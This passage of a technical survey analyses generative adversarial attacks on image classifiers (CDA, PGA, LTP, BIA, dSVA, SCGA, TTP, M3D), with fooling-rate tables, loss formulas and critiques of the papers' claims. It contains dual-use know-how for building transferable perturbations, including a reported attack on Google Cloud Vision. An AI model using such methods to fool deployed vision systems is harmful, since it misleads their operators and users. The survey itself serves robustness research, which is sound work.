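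| VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | 41.0% | 42.6% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 87.0% | 88.9% | 95.4% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 85.9% | 88.8% | 93.3% | 45.5% |

The figures near 99% are for transfer between two very similar networks. CDA did worse than the older universal perturbation when transferring from either VGG network to ResNet-152, regardless of which images the generator trained on, but did far better when transferring from ResNet-152 to the VGG networks.

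GAP's results suggested that its training had missed better solutions on VGG-16, and CDA's results support this. With the same perturbation budget, white-box access and another ResNet generator, CDA fooled VGG-16 on 99.6% of images when trained on paintings and 99.8% when trained on ImageNet, compared with 80.8% for GAP.

With a budget of 16 and Inception v3 as the surrogate, Naseer and colleagues compared CDA with TI-DIM, an iterative attack designed to transfer. CDA's generator trained on paintings fooled three unseen, undefended classifiers on an average of 99.5% of images, compared with 67.9% for TI-DIM. Against three adversarially trained classifiers, CDA averaged 69.6% and TI-DIM 43.8%. Slightly blurring the generator's output before enforcing the budget raised CDA's average against these classifiers to 81.7%. Naseer and colleagues report an "absolute gain" of 46.6% and 86.5%, but these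 are relative increases, and the absolute gains are 32 and 38 percentage points.

Training the generator for longer improved transfer to undefended classifiers but weakened it against adversarially trained ones, so Naseer and colleagues stopped early when attacking defended models. To do the same, an attacker would need to know that the victim is adversarially trained, and would probably need a similar model to decide when to stop.

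### Does the loss explain the transfer?

Most of the transfer across image types doesn't depend on Naseer and colleagues' new relativistic loss. In their experiments, a generator trained on paintings with plain cross-entropy fooled VGG-16 on 79% of ImageNet images, and the relativistic loss raised that to 87%. These results don't fit well with their explanation that the relativistic loss gives the generator a "contrastive" signal that doesn't depend on the distribution of its training images.

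Replacing paintings with ImageNet images in training raised the fooling rate of attacks from ResNet-152 on VGG-16 by another 8 points, about as much as the relativistic loss had. This is some evidence that the signal depends on the distribution, since otherwise the choice of training images should matter little. The effect is less clear for other pairs of models, and comics sometimes did better than ImageNet.

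The best test changes the surrogate too. Naseer and colleagues trained generators against CheXNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and attacked ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 10:

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random Gaussian noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| CDA, chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| CDA, paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
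| CDA, comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

Without an ImageNet surrogate, CDA's fooling rates fall below 50%. When trained on X-rays, it beats random noise by only 4 percentage points on ResNet-50 and 3 on DenseNet-121, even though the surrogate, CheXNet, is also a DenseNet-121. The rates of about 88% and 72% highlighted for this setting in the paper's conclusion are for a perturbation budget of 32, at which random noise alone fools VGG-19 on 61% of images.

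A simpler explanation is that the generator gets most of the information it needs about ImageNet from the surrogate. It can learn which patterns disturb the surrogate's features from almost any varied set of pictures, and other ImageNet classifiers have similar features. Class impressions, the synthetic images that Mopuri and colleagues extracted from a classifier, also support this explanation. The relativistic loss still helps, but perhaps only because it makes training more effective. Comparing its gain on paintings with its gain on ImageNet images would help to settle this. In CDA's supplement, the relativistic loss also beats cross-entropy on ImageNet classes left out of training, but that result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

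### A game against a class of classifiers

CDA trains against one fixed surrogate, so its generator can learn weaknesses that the victim doesn't have. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, make the surrogate fight back. Their attacker doesn't know the victim but knows a class $\mathcal F$ of classifiers that contains it, such as all networks with a given architecture. The attacker also has labelled images similar to the victim's training data. A generator $g$ and a classifier $f$ from $\mathcal F$ then play the game

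$$\max_{g}\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where $z$ is random noise and every perturbation stays within the budget. The generator tries to raise the first term. The classifier tries to label the attacked images correctly, and the second term, weighted by $\lambda$, makes it perform well on clean images too. In training, gradient steps update both networks, so the generator can't rely on a weakness that the classifier is able to correct.

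Randomness can help the attacker. Suppose $\mathcal F$ contains two classifiers, and one attack causes a loss of 2.0 on the first and 0.2 on the second, while another attack does the reverse. Either attack alone guarantees a loss of only 0.2, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an average loss of 1.1, whichever classifier is the victim.

In their main theorem, Bose and colleagues prove that swapping the max and min in the game does not change its value. They assume that the loss, the distance and the class $\mathcal F$ are convex, and that the generator can represent any measurable function within the budget. A class is convex if averaging the outputs of any two of its classifiers gives another classifier in the class. Under these assumptions, the game has an equilibrium, at which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

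Let $V$ be the game's value at equilibrium. Against the equilibrium generator, every classifier $f$ in $\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(f(x'),y)\big]\ \ge\ V-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where $x'$ is the attacked image. The bound is strongest for a victim with a low loss on clean images. But it's a bound on average loss, which doesn't guarantee any particular success rate. A classifier could have an average loss of 0.5 by giving every true label a probability of 61%, and it would then make no mistakes.

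Bose and colleagues also prove that enlarging the set of classifiers $\mathcal F$ can't raise the lowest loss any of them can achieve on a given set of attacked images. The guarantee can therefore weaken when the attacker knows less about the victim and has to consider a larger $\mathcal F$.

The theorem covers the class of all measurable functions and linear classifiers on fixed features. For linear classifiers on raw pixels with an $L_\infty$ budget, the equilibrium attack needs no randomness and is the usual worst-case shift against a linear classifier, $-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*)$, where $w^*$ are the weights of the classifier that best resists such shifts. Neural networks of a fixed architecture don't form a convex class, and Bose and colleagues state that their proof doesn't cover them. Bose and colleagues also don't prove that gradient training finds the equilibrium.

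Their experiments are therefore the only evidence for neural networks. In one test, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and had similar training images but not the same ones. The generator succeeded on 89.5% of MNIST images, about the same as the best iterative transfer attack, and on 87.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 84.0% for the best iterative attack. The perturbation limits were 0.3 on MNIST and about 8 brightness steps on CIFAR-10.

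The advantage was larger when the attacker knew the training data but not the architecture. The table averages the error rates of five kinds of CIFAR-10 victim, one of which shares the surrogate's architecture.

| Surrogate | Best iterative attack | Adversarial Example Games |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 68.2% | 92.4% |
| VGG-16 | 62.7% | 92.5% |

These comparisons don't separate the effect of the game from that of using a generator, because all the baselines are iterative. The attack was much weaker against a CIFAR-10 model defended by PGD training, raising the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. Bose and colleagues didn't test the attack on ImageNet, and they call scaling to datasets of that size a major challenge.

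### Training both networks from scratch

The attacker in *PGA* (Prior-free Generative Attack), a paper from the 2026 computer-vision conference CVPR, starts with even less: a few thousand unlabelled images and no pretrained model. The attacker first trains a surrogate and then a generator.

Without labels, the surrogate has to learn by self-supervision, which creates a training task from the images themselves. SimSiam, one such method, alters an image in two ways and trains a network to give both versions similar features. With few images, the network can learn a degenerate solution, such as giving every image nearly the same features. To prevent this, PGA uses a curriculum that starts with easy tasks and gradually adds harder ones that require the network to tell images apart.

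The generator then learns to disturb the surrogate's intermediate features. Generators trained on little data without labels tend to produce repetitive or scattered patterns that miss parts of the image. PGA therefore adds one loss term that guides the perturbation region by region and another that keeps it consistent across the image.

*PGA* reports tests with a budget of 16 on 14 ImageNet classifiers, of which nine are convolutional networks and five are vision transformers or related networks that process an image as a set of patches. With 4,000 ImageNet training images, the average success rate was 71.4% on the convolutional networks and 47.5% on the others. The next table gives the two averages, in the same order, for smaller or less suitable training sets. The rival attacks used surrogates trained with SimSiam on the same images.

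| Training images | CDA | Best rival average | PGA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 from ImageNet | 46.6% / 27.8% | 54.3% / 30.6% | 67.6% / 42.5% |
| 4,000 paintings | 47.1% / 27.1% | 56.4% / 32.3% | 62.4% / 41.7% |
| 4,000 flower photographs | 45.9% / 25.9% | 54.5% / 34.4% | 64.4% / 43.7% |

Replacing ImageNet photographs with the same number of paintings lowered PGA's score on convolutional networks by 9 points, so its training images matter. CDA performed poorly in a setting it wasn't designed for. Its loss needs class scores, and a SimSiam surrogate has no classes.

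Most of PGA's lead comes from better surrogate training. *PGA* also trained BIA, an existing type of generator, against surrogates made in different ways. BIA averaged 54.2% on convolutional networks with a SimSiam surrogate and 65.4% with PGA's surrogate. Adding PGA's generator losses raised the average to 71.4%.

The success rates behind these averages vary widely between victims. With 2,000 ImageNet images, PGA succeeded on 94% of images against VGG-16 but only 16% against Swin-B, a vision transformer. Its results also depend on which layer of the surrogate the generator attacks. The chosen layer gave 71.4% on convolutional networks, while the other four gave between 39% and 66%. An attacker with no access to the victims couldn't measure which layer works best, although earlier attacks on internal features had also worked best on intermediate layers. The weights of the two extra loss terms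 mattered much less, since changing either one to between 0.25 and 1.75 times its default lowered the success rate by at most 4 percentage points.

A curriculum can also guide the generator's training. *Generative attack in complex real-world scenarios* (2026) describes GACRS, which selects simpler training images first and more complex ones later, to help perturbations work on crowded scenes with overlapping objects as well as on pictures of a single object. GACRS still requires a pretrained model, CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text.

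The paper reports that GACRS consistently outperforms similar attacks across models, kinds of images and tasks. But GACRS also changes how it selects text for CLIP, so we can't tell from its lead how much the curriculum contributes. PGA's 11-point gain from surrogate training is also hard to attribute to the curriculum, because the comparison with SimSiam changes the training tasks as well as their order.

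## Attacking internal features for transfer

CDA trains its generator on the surrogate's class scores, which are the last thing the network computes. Before that, each layer outputs a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that record where in the image a learned pattern appears. A generator can train on these maps instead. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Different classifiers compute similar features in their early and middle layers.
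2. Class scores are specific to one model, so a generator trained on them learns weaknesses that other models lack.
3. Disrupting the middle features also disrupts everything computed from them, including the label.

If all three are true, perturbations that disrupt a surrogate's features should transfer better than perturbations aimed at its scores.

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) based its argument on pictures of what individual filters respond to. In convolutional networks, the first layers responded to colours and edges, the middle layers to textures, and the last layers to objects. The textures looked much the same from one network to another.

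### Pushing feature maps apart

Their attack, LTP, uses one layer $\ell$ of a frozen surrogate. If $f_\ell(x)$ is that layer's output for the clean image and $x'$ is the generator's output after clipping to the budget, the generator trains to maximise

$$\|f_\ell(x)-f_\ell(x')\|_F^2,$$

the sum of squared differences over every position and channel. The loss needs no labels.

Nakka and Salzmann compared LTP with GAP and CDA on five ImageNet classifiers, each serving as both surrogate and victim, with a budget of 10 brightness steps. The first four rows of the table below give fooling rates averaged over all 25 pairings, including the five in which the surrogate is the victim. In the last three rows, the surrogate is a model that diagnoses chest X-rays.

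| Surrogate | Training images | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ImageNet classifiers | ImageNet | 78.5% | 81.1% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet classifiers | Comics | 76.9% | 80.5% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet classifiers | Paintings | 72.9% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet classifiers | Chest X-rays | 41.2% | 40.6% | 62.0% |
| X-ray classifier | Comics | 60.9% | 51.9% | 70.3% |
| X-ray classifier | Paintings | 68.0% | 57.5% | 70.7% |
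| X-ray classifier | Chest X-rays | 37.1% | 34.5% | 60.4% |

The ImageNet results support the second premise. When trained on ImageNet, all three attacks fooled their own surrogates on more than 96% of images, so LTP's lead comes from transfer. The lead also shrinks when the victim resembles the surrogate. When both came from the ResNet family, LTP beat CDA by an average of only 1.7 percentage points.

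The results with the X-ray surrogate support the premise less well. Its class scores are for chest diseases, yet GAP, which trains on those scores, came within 3 points of LTP when both used paintings. Baseline results also differ between studies. CDA trained on paintings fooled DenseNet-121 on 55.3% of images in this experiment, but Naseer and colleagues reported 29.0% for the same victim, budget and kind of surrogate.

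### How much depends on the layer

To test the first premise, Nakka and Salzmann measured how similarly pairs of networks represent the same 500 images, using centred kernel alignment, a score that equals 1 for equivalent representations. The middle layers of VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 scored up to 0.79, compared with 0.45 for their last measured layers. However, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 scored 0.83 in earlier layers and still 0.74 in the last ones. Similarity therefore can't fully explain why the middle layers are the best to attack.

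Nakka and Salzmann trained generators against about five layers of each surrogate and found that attacks on a middle layer, such as the first convolution of VGG-16's fourth block, nearly always transferred best. Attacks on the first layers needed a larger perturbation budget, while attacks on the last layers worked on the surrogate but transferred poorly. For each surrogate, the best layer was almost always the same regardless of the victim or the training images. An attacker could therefore choose the layer by testing on any spare classifier, although Nakka and Salzmann don't guarantee that their choices are optimal.

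The third premise is incomplete, because disrupting a surrogate's features doesn't guarantee transfer. Ten steps of PGD with the same loss fooled the surrogates on 94% to 99.7% of images but fooled other classifiers on only 41.8%, while the generator fooled those classifiers on 86.8%. Something about training one network on many images must produce much of the transfer. Ten steps of plain PGD is a weak transfer attack, though, so the comparison probably exaggerates the generator's advantage.

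LTP's loss can also be large when most features are unchanged. Changing one channel by 10 and leaving three alone gives a squared distance of 100, while changing all four by 4 gives 64. *NAT* (2025) found that, in practice, LTP's generator mostly disrupted a few channels that represent closely related concepts. NAT therefore trains generators to disrupt individual channels, which it calls neurons.

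Disrupting features also does not transfer well to robust models. With SqueezeNet as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, LTP raised the error rate of a group of adversarially trained Inception models by 33.7 points, compared with 25.6 for CDA. Against a PGD-trained ResNet-50, LTP added only 3.3 points and CDA added 5.4.

### Victims with different classes

The premise about class scores should matter most when the victim's classes are entirely different from the surrogate's. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* with BIA, which trains its generator using only ImageNet images and an ImageNet surrogate. The victim models classify images into other categories, such as bird species or car models.

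BIA minimises the cosine similarity between clean and adversarial features at one layer. Cosine similarity depends on the features' direction but not their overall size. If the clean features are $(3,4)$, changing them to $(6,8)$ gives a squared distance of 25, which LTP's loss rewards, but leaves the cosine similarity at 1. Changing them to $(4,-3)$ lowers the similarity to 0.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two additions to this loss. Random normalisation varies the brightness and contrast of the training images before they enter the surrogate, to imitate datasets with different pixel statistics. The other addition, called domain-agnostic attention, averages a layer's $C$ channels into a single map,

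$$A=\frac{1}{C}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{C} f_{\ell,i}(x)\right|,$$

and multiplies both sets of features by it before comparing them. Positions where many channels respond together, often on the main object, then count for more.

The table gives the victim models' average accuracy after the attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The coarse-grained datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. The fine-grained datasets contain images of birds, cars and aircraft. Without an attack, average accuracy is 85.4% on the coarse-grained tasks and 90.9% on the fine-grained ones.

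| Victims | Surrogate | CDA | BIA | BIA with attention | BIA with normalisation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coarse | VGG-16 | 66.0% | 59.9% | 59.7% | 57.3% |
| Coarse | VGG-19 | 74.3% | 59.9% | 60.1% | 58.3% |
| Coarse | ResNet-152 | 65.9% | 64.6% | 64.8% | 62.0% |
| Coarse | DenseNet-169 | 65.1% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 62.9% |
| Fine | VGG-16 | 69.9% | 51.1% | 40.7% | 43.2% |
| Fine | VGG-19 | 63.6% | 58.7% | 42.7% | 47.8% |

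The feature loss beat CDA's class-score loss in every row but one. The exception was on the coarse-grained tasks with DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, where plain BIA was slightly weaker than CDA. The advantage therefore depends on the surrogate or on the layer chosen in it.

Normalisation helped everywhere. Attention changed the coarse-grained averages by less than a percentage point in either direction, but it helped more than normalisation on the fine-grained tasks. Results also varied widely between the coarse-grained datasets. Plain BIA with VGG-16 cut accuracy from 93.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 96.0% to 90.4% on SVHN. SVHN's house numbers look little like ImageNet photographs, and their pixel values vary about half as much.

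### Adding CLIP and frequency bands

Two later attacks add to BIA's feature loss. GAMA (2022), designed for scenes with several objects, adds a loss based on CLIP's image and text features, so the generator also learns to change what CLIP encodes about the scene as a whole. The attacker needs CLIP only during training.

FACL-Attack (2024) randomises the training images' lowest frequencies, which carry broad shapes, and their highest, which carry fine texture. These two bands differ most between datasets. The method trains the generator to separate clean from adversarial features in the middle band.

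*Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared these attacks on the fine-grained tasks with VGG-16 as the surrogate. The victims' accuracy was 51.1% under plain BIA, 48.6% under GAMA, 44.1% under FACL-Attack, and 43.9% under PDCL-Attack, which also uses CLIP. However, BIA with attention had already lowered accuracy to 40.7% in 2022 with the same surrogate and budget. The later comparison includes only plain BIA, so it overstates the progress since then.

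### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

All of these attacks use convolutional surrogates. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* instead introduces dSVA, which trains one generator against two vision transformers that learned without labels, DINO and MAE. DINO learned to produce matching features for different views of an image, which favours overall shape, while MAE learned to fill in hidden patches, which favours local texture.

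In a transformer's attention layers, each patch has a query, a key and a value. Comparing one patch's query with the others' keys determines how much of their values it takes in. dSVA minimises the cosine similarity between clean and adversarial keys in DINO and between clean and adversarial queries in MAE, giving more weight to patches that receive more attention. It uses the next-to-last layer of each network, so LTP's choice of middle layers doesn't carry over. This makes some sense, because training without labels doesn't push the late layers to specialise in a set of classes.

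The table averages fooling rates over six convolutional networks and five vision transformers, with a budget of 10 and 1,000 test images.

| Attack | Surrogate | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CDA | VGG-19 | 69.8% | 20.6% |
| BIA | VGG-19 | 79.7% | 23.5% |
| CDA | ResNet-152 | 80.5% | 20.1% |
| BIA | ResNet-152 | 80.5% | 25.1% |
| CDA | DenseNet-169 | 85.9% | 41.0% |
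| BIA | DenseNet-169 | 83.9% | 22.9% |
| CDA | ViT-B/16 | 84.7% | 63.6% |
| BIA | ViT-B/16 | 34.5% | 13.2% |
| dSVA | DINO | 78.8% | 45.9% |
| dSVA | MAE | 83.4% | 48.1% |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7% | 63.6% |

Generators trained against convolutional surrogates transfer well to other convolutional networks but poorly to transformers, whichever loss they use. The first premise therefore holds mainly within one kind of architecture. Transfer from transformers to convolutional networks is much better, and CDA and dSVA achieve high fooling rates on both kinds of victim when trained against a transformer.

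The ViT-B/16 results are the strongest evidence against the premise about class scores. With this ordinary, label-trained transformer as the surrogate, CDA's class-score loss beat BIA's feature loss on all 12 victims, including one network of another design. CDA also matched the full version of dSVA on transformers, using one surrogate instead of two. BIA had chosen layers only in convolutional networks, so part of its failure may come from attacking the wrong layer of the transformer.

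On convolutional victims, dSVA beat CDA by 7 points. Its two surrogates may well complement each other, since the generator trained against both did better than those trained against either one alone. But training against several models also helped ATNs and NAG, and the comparison doesn't include a generator trained against two transformers that learned with labels.

### Constraining the generator's own layers

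LTP, BIA and dSVA all attack features inside the surrogate, whereas Jeong and colleagues studied the features inside the generator. They found that the first two of a standard generator's six residual blocks kept the outline of the main object, while later blocks blurred it. Their semantically consistent generative attack (SCGA) tries to preserve the outline in the early blocks so that later blocks concentrate the perturbation on and around the object.

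SCGA trains two copies of the generator. The student, with weights $\theta$, learns by gradient descent. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the student's:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta.$$

Averaging smooths out short-lived changes in the student's features. A consistency loss then keeps the student close to the teacher in the first two blocks:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{2} w_\ell\,\max\!\big(0,\ \tau-\cos(g_\ell,g'_\ell)\big),$$

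where $g_\ell$ and $g'_\ell$ are the student's and teacher's features, $w_\ell$ is a learned weight and $\tau$ is the similarity above which the penalty disappears. Training adds 0.7 times this loss to the original attack's loss. The attacker keeps only the teacher, so an attack still takes one forward pass.

Jeong and colleagues added SCGA to six existing attacks. The table gives average accuracy on the fine-grained tasks before and after adding it, then the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 11 convolutional networks and six transformers trained on ImageNet. A negative change means SCGA made the attack stronger.

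| Original attack | Fine-grained, original | Fine-grained, with SCGA | Change, convolutional | Change, transformers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CDA | 69.9% | 54.8% | −13.4 | +0.1 |
| LTP | 49.9% | 40.8% | −8.0 | −3.6 |
| BIA | 51.1% | 47.1% | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| GAMA | 48.6% | 46.1% | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| FACL-Attack | 44.1% | 41.8% | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| PDCL-Attack | 43.9% | 43.1% | −0.2 | 0.0 |

SCGA helped CDA and LTP a lot and the other four much less. Only LTP gained more than a point on transformers. On the fine-grained tasks, the best combination, LTP with SCGA, only matched BIA with attention.

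LTP's gain also fits the explanation poorly. Jeong and colleagues measured how much each block's features overlapped with the main object, and linked less variation between blocks to better transfer. SCGA reduced this variation for five of the six attacks but increased it for LTP, from 2.59 to 2.98. LTP still improved more than any other attack except CDA.

The ablations, all on BIA, raise further doubts. They report the attack success rate over images that the victim originally labelled correctly.

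| Version | ImageNet victims | Fine-grained victims |
|---|---:|---:|
| BIA alone | 42.6% | 45.0% |
| Plain copy as teacher, no consistency loss | 41.0% | 44.2% |
| Plain copy as teacher, with consistency loss | 42.8% | 46.4% |
| Averaged teacher, no consistency loss | 33.4% | 47.6% |
| Full SCGA, early blocks | 44.0% | 49.0% |
| Full SCGA, middle blocks | 41.9% | 44.9% |
| Full SCGA, late blocks | 41.9% | 47.0% |
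| Full SCGA, all blocks | 41.7% | 44.7% |

The consistency loss worked best in the early blocks. On ImageNet victim models, applying it anywhere else was slightly worse than leaving SCGA out. The averaged teacher alone cut attack success on these models by 9 points, although Jeong and colleagues write that each component improves performance.

The second row suggests how noisy these results are. Without a consistency loss, a teacher that merely copies the student shouldn't affect the attack, yet success on ImageNet victims fell by 1.5 points. That drop may be ordinary variation between training runs, and it is as large as full SCGA's gain on the same victims. The 4-point gain on fine-grained victims is more convincing, but it depends on the averaging rate. With a rate of 0.98 instead of 0.999, accuracy after the attack was 51.2%, no better for the attacker than BIA's 51.1%. Jeong and colleagues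 chose 0.999 after comparing results on these same test tasks.

SCGA also did little against adversarially trained models, raising BIA's success rate by less than one point on each of three. It helped more against defences that only alter the input, adding 7 points against random resizing and padding, for example.

### Counting accidental corrections

An untargeted attack can change a wrong label to the right one. Jeong and colleagues introduced the Accidental Correction Rate (ACR), the share of originally misclassified images that the victim labels correctly after the attack. In the earlier hypothetical test, the attack corrected 20 of 100 misclassified images, so its ACR is 20%.

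ACR makes these corrections visible, but it can be calculated from more familiar figures. Let $A$ be the victim's accuracy before the attack, $A'$ its accuracy afterwards, and $S$ the success rate over images it originally labelled correctly. Then

$$A' = A(1-S) + (1-A)\,\mathrm{ACR}.$$

In the hypothetical test, $A=0.9$ and $S=800/900$, so the two terms are 0.10 and 0.02, which add up to the robust accuracy of 12%.

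The second term is usually small. On ImageNet victim models, BIA's ACR was 8.5% without SCGA and 8.3% with it. Since these models misclassify about 26% of clean images, accidental corrections add only about 2 points to their accuracy under attack. On the fine-grained tasks, they add about 1 point.

One of the paper's tables appears to swap ACR and the fooling rate in its rows for the original attacks. It lists a fooling rate of 8.5% and an ACR of 50.3% for BIA on birds. But BIA's success rate there was 46% and the victim models were 87% accurate without an attack, so at least 40% of the labels must have changed.

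## Targeted transfer with one generator for many classes

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack needs one particular label. Suppose the surrogate and the victim both give three classes the scores $(5,1,0)$, and a perturbation changes these to $(1,2,4)$ on the surrogate and $(1,4,3)$ on the victim. Both models no longer predict the original label, class 1, but only the surrogate predicts the target, class 3.

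Iterative attacks can fail almost completely at targeted transfer. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) tested an iterative attack with momentum, using VGG-19 as the surrogate and a budget of 16 brightness steps. The attack made VGG-19 predict the target class for 99.9% of images, but it succeeded on only 0.7% with ResNet-50. They attribute the failure to the attack's reliance on class boundaries, which vary from one classifier to another.

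Generators transfer better, but the early ones needed a separate network for each target class. ATNs, GAP and the targeted form of CDA take only an image as input. The target class appears only in the training loss, so training fixes it in the weights, and covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would require 1,000 networks.

### Matching photographs of the target class

Naseer and colleagues' method, Transferable Targeted Perturbations (TTP), still trains one generator per class, but it uses 1,300 photographs of the target class along with 50,000 ordinary images. The generator outputs a whole image, which TTP blurs slightly and clips to within the budget.

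Let $p'_i$ and $q_i$ be a frozen surrogate's softmax outputs for the perturbed images and the target photographs. With the two sets paired at random in batches of $N$, the main loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p'_i\,\|\,q_i)+\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p'_i)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. A second loss, $\mathcal L^{\text{aug}}$, applies the same formula to rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the ordinary images, which the generator then perturbs.

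Naseer and colleagues argue that TTP doesn't depend on class boundaries. But when the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, its outputs are the 1,000 class scores, so TTP differs from earlier attacks mainly in the scores it aims for. Suppose a target photograph gives $q=(0.05,0.25,0.70)$ and a perturbed image gives $p'=(0.15,0.05,0.80)$, with class 3 as the target. The gradients with respect to the scores are:

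| Loss | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| TTP's main loss | 0.24 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

Training moves the scores in the direction opposite to the loss gradient. Cross-entropy raises the target's score further, while TTP mostly raises the score of class 2, because the surrogate assigns some probability to class 2 on real photographs of the target.

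The paper calls this "distribution matching", which slightly overstates what it does. Because perturbed images are paired with target photographs at random, the expected loss is lowest when every perturbed image produces the same output, a compromise between the outputs for all the target photographs. The main loss therefore doesn't reward the generator for reproducing the variety within the class.

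A third loss deals with relations between images. Let $h(x)$ be the surrogate's output vector, $x'_i$ a perturbed image, $\tilde x'_j$ a perturbed copy from the altered set and $t_i$ a target photograph. TTP computes two tables of cosine similarities,

$$S^s_{ij}=\cos\big(h(x'_i),h(\tilde x'_j)\big),\qquad S^t_{ij}=\cos\big(h(t_i),h(t_j)\big),$$

applies softmax to each row to get $\bar S^s$ and $\bar S^t$, and minimises

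$$\mathcal L^{\text{sim}}=\sum_{i,j}\left[\bar S^t_{ij}\log\frac{\bar S^t_{ij}}{\bar S^s_{ij}}+\bar S^s_{ij}\log\frac{\bar S^s_{ij}}{\bar S^t_{ij}}\right].$$

Every photograph has a similarity of 1 with itself, so if different target photographs have a similarity of 0.8, this loss trains the generator to make each perturbed image 0.2 more similar to its own altered copy than to the others. The full loss is $\mathcal L+\mathcal L^{\text{aug}}+\mathcal L^{\text{sim}}$.

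The table gives targeted success rates with a perturbation budget of 16, averaged over ten target classes and four unseen victim models. DIM is an iterative attack that randomly resizes the image at each step.

| Surrogate | DIM | GAP | CDA | TTP | TTP, trained on paintings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VGG-19 | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.6% | 37.9% | 36.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.1% | 40.2% | 46.8% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
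| ResNet-50 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 69.4% | 79.7% | 77.5% |

Replacing the 50,000 ordinary images with paintings made little difference. Even with MoCo, a surrogate trained without labels, TTP beat GAP and CDA, which used surrogates trained with labels, but the attacker still needs photographs of the target class. TTP largely failed against adversarially trained models. Its success rate was 0.6% on a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of just one brightness step.

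### A bound based on disagreement between models

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, start from a bound on how often a targeted attack fails. Let $\mathcal H$ be a set of classifiers that all perform well on the task and include both the surrogate $h_s$ and the victim $h_b$. Let $f_t$ be a function that labels every image as the target, and let $\mathcal E(h,h')$ measure how much two classifiers disagree on adversarial images. Then, with high probability,

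$$\mathcal E(h_b,f_t)\ \le\ \hat{\mathcal E}(h_s,f_t)+\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\hat{\mathcal E}(h,h')+\Omega,$$

where a hat marks an estimate from a finite sample of images and $\Omega$ covers the error from sampling.

The proof first uses the triangle inequality to bound the victim's disagreement with the target by the surrogate's disagreement with the target plus the disagreement between surrogate and victim. The attacker can't measure this second term, so the proof replaces it with the largest disagreement between any two members of $\mathcal H$. It then replaces true averages with sample averages, which adds $\Omega$. For example, if the attack fails on the surrogate for 3% of images and no two members of $\mathcal H$ disagree on more than 10%, it fails on the victim for at most 13%, ignoring $\Omega$.

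The resulting attack, M3D, looks for this largest disagreement with two trainable surrogates, $D_1$ and $D_2$. The paper calls them discriminators, but they are ordinary classifiers that start from pretrained weights and share an architecture. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With the generator $G$ fixed, $D_1$ and $D_2$ learn to label clean images correctly while disagreeing as much as possible on adversarial ones. They minimise $\mathcal L_c-\mathcal L_d$, where $\mathcal L_c$ is their cross-entropy on clean images and $\mathcal L_d$ is the average $L_1$ distance between their outputs on adversarial images.
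2. With both classifiers fixed, the generator minimises $\mathcal L_a+\mathcal L_d$, where $\mathcal L_a$ is the cross-entropy for the target class on both. It tries to reach the target while leaving them nothing to disagree about.

In Adversarial Example Games, the surrogate learns to label attacked images correctly. M3D's surrogates only learn to disagree about them.

The bound doesn't guarantee that M3D will work. High accuracy on clean images barely limits how a classifier labels adversarial ones, so the largest disagreement within $\mathcal H$ could be very large. If $\mathcal H$ contains one classifier that labels every adversarial image as the target and a robust one that labels them all correctly, they disagree on every image and the bound is useless. Two networks with the same architecture can also miss the largest disagreement, so $\mathcal L_d$ may be far below it. The attack also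 ignores $\Omega$ and uses cross-entropy, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality that the proof needs.

M3D still transfers very well. In the same test as TTP, its success rate averaged 74.6% with VGG-19 as the surrogate, 91.9% with DenseNet-121 and 93.6% with ResNet-50. Zhao and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, with 100 images for each of five targets. On average, M3D succeeded on 38% of the images and TTP on 12%. The scoring was lenient, since the target only had to appear among the ten labels returned, and "dog" counted as a success when the target was "bulldog".

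Their ablation with ResNet-50 shows where the gain comes from:

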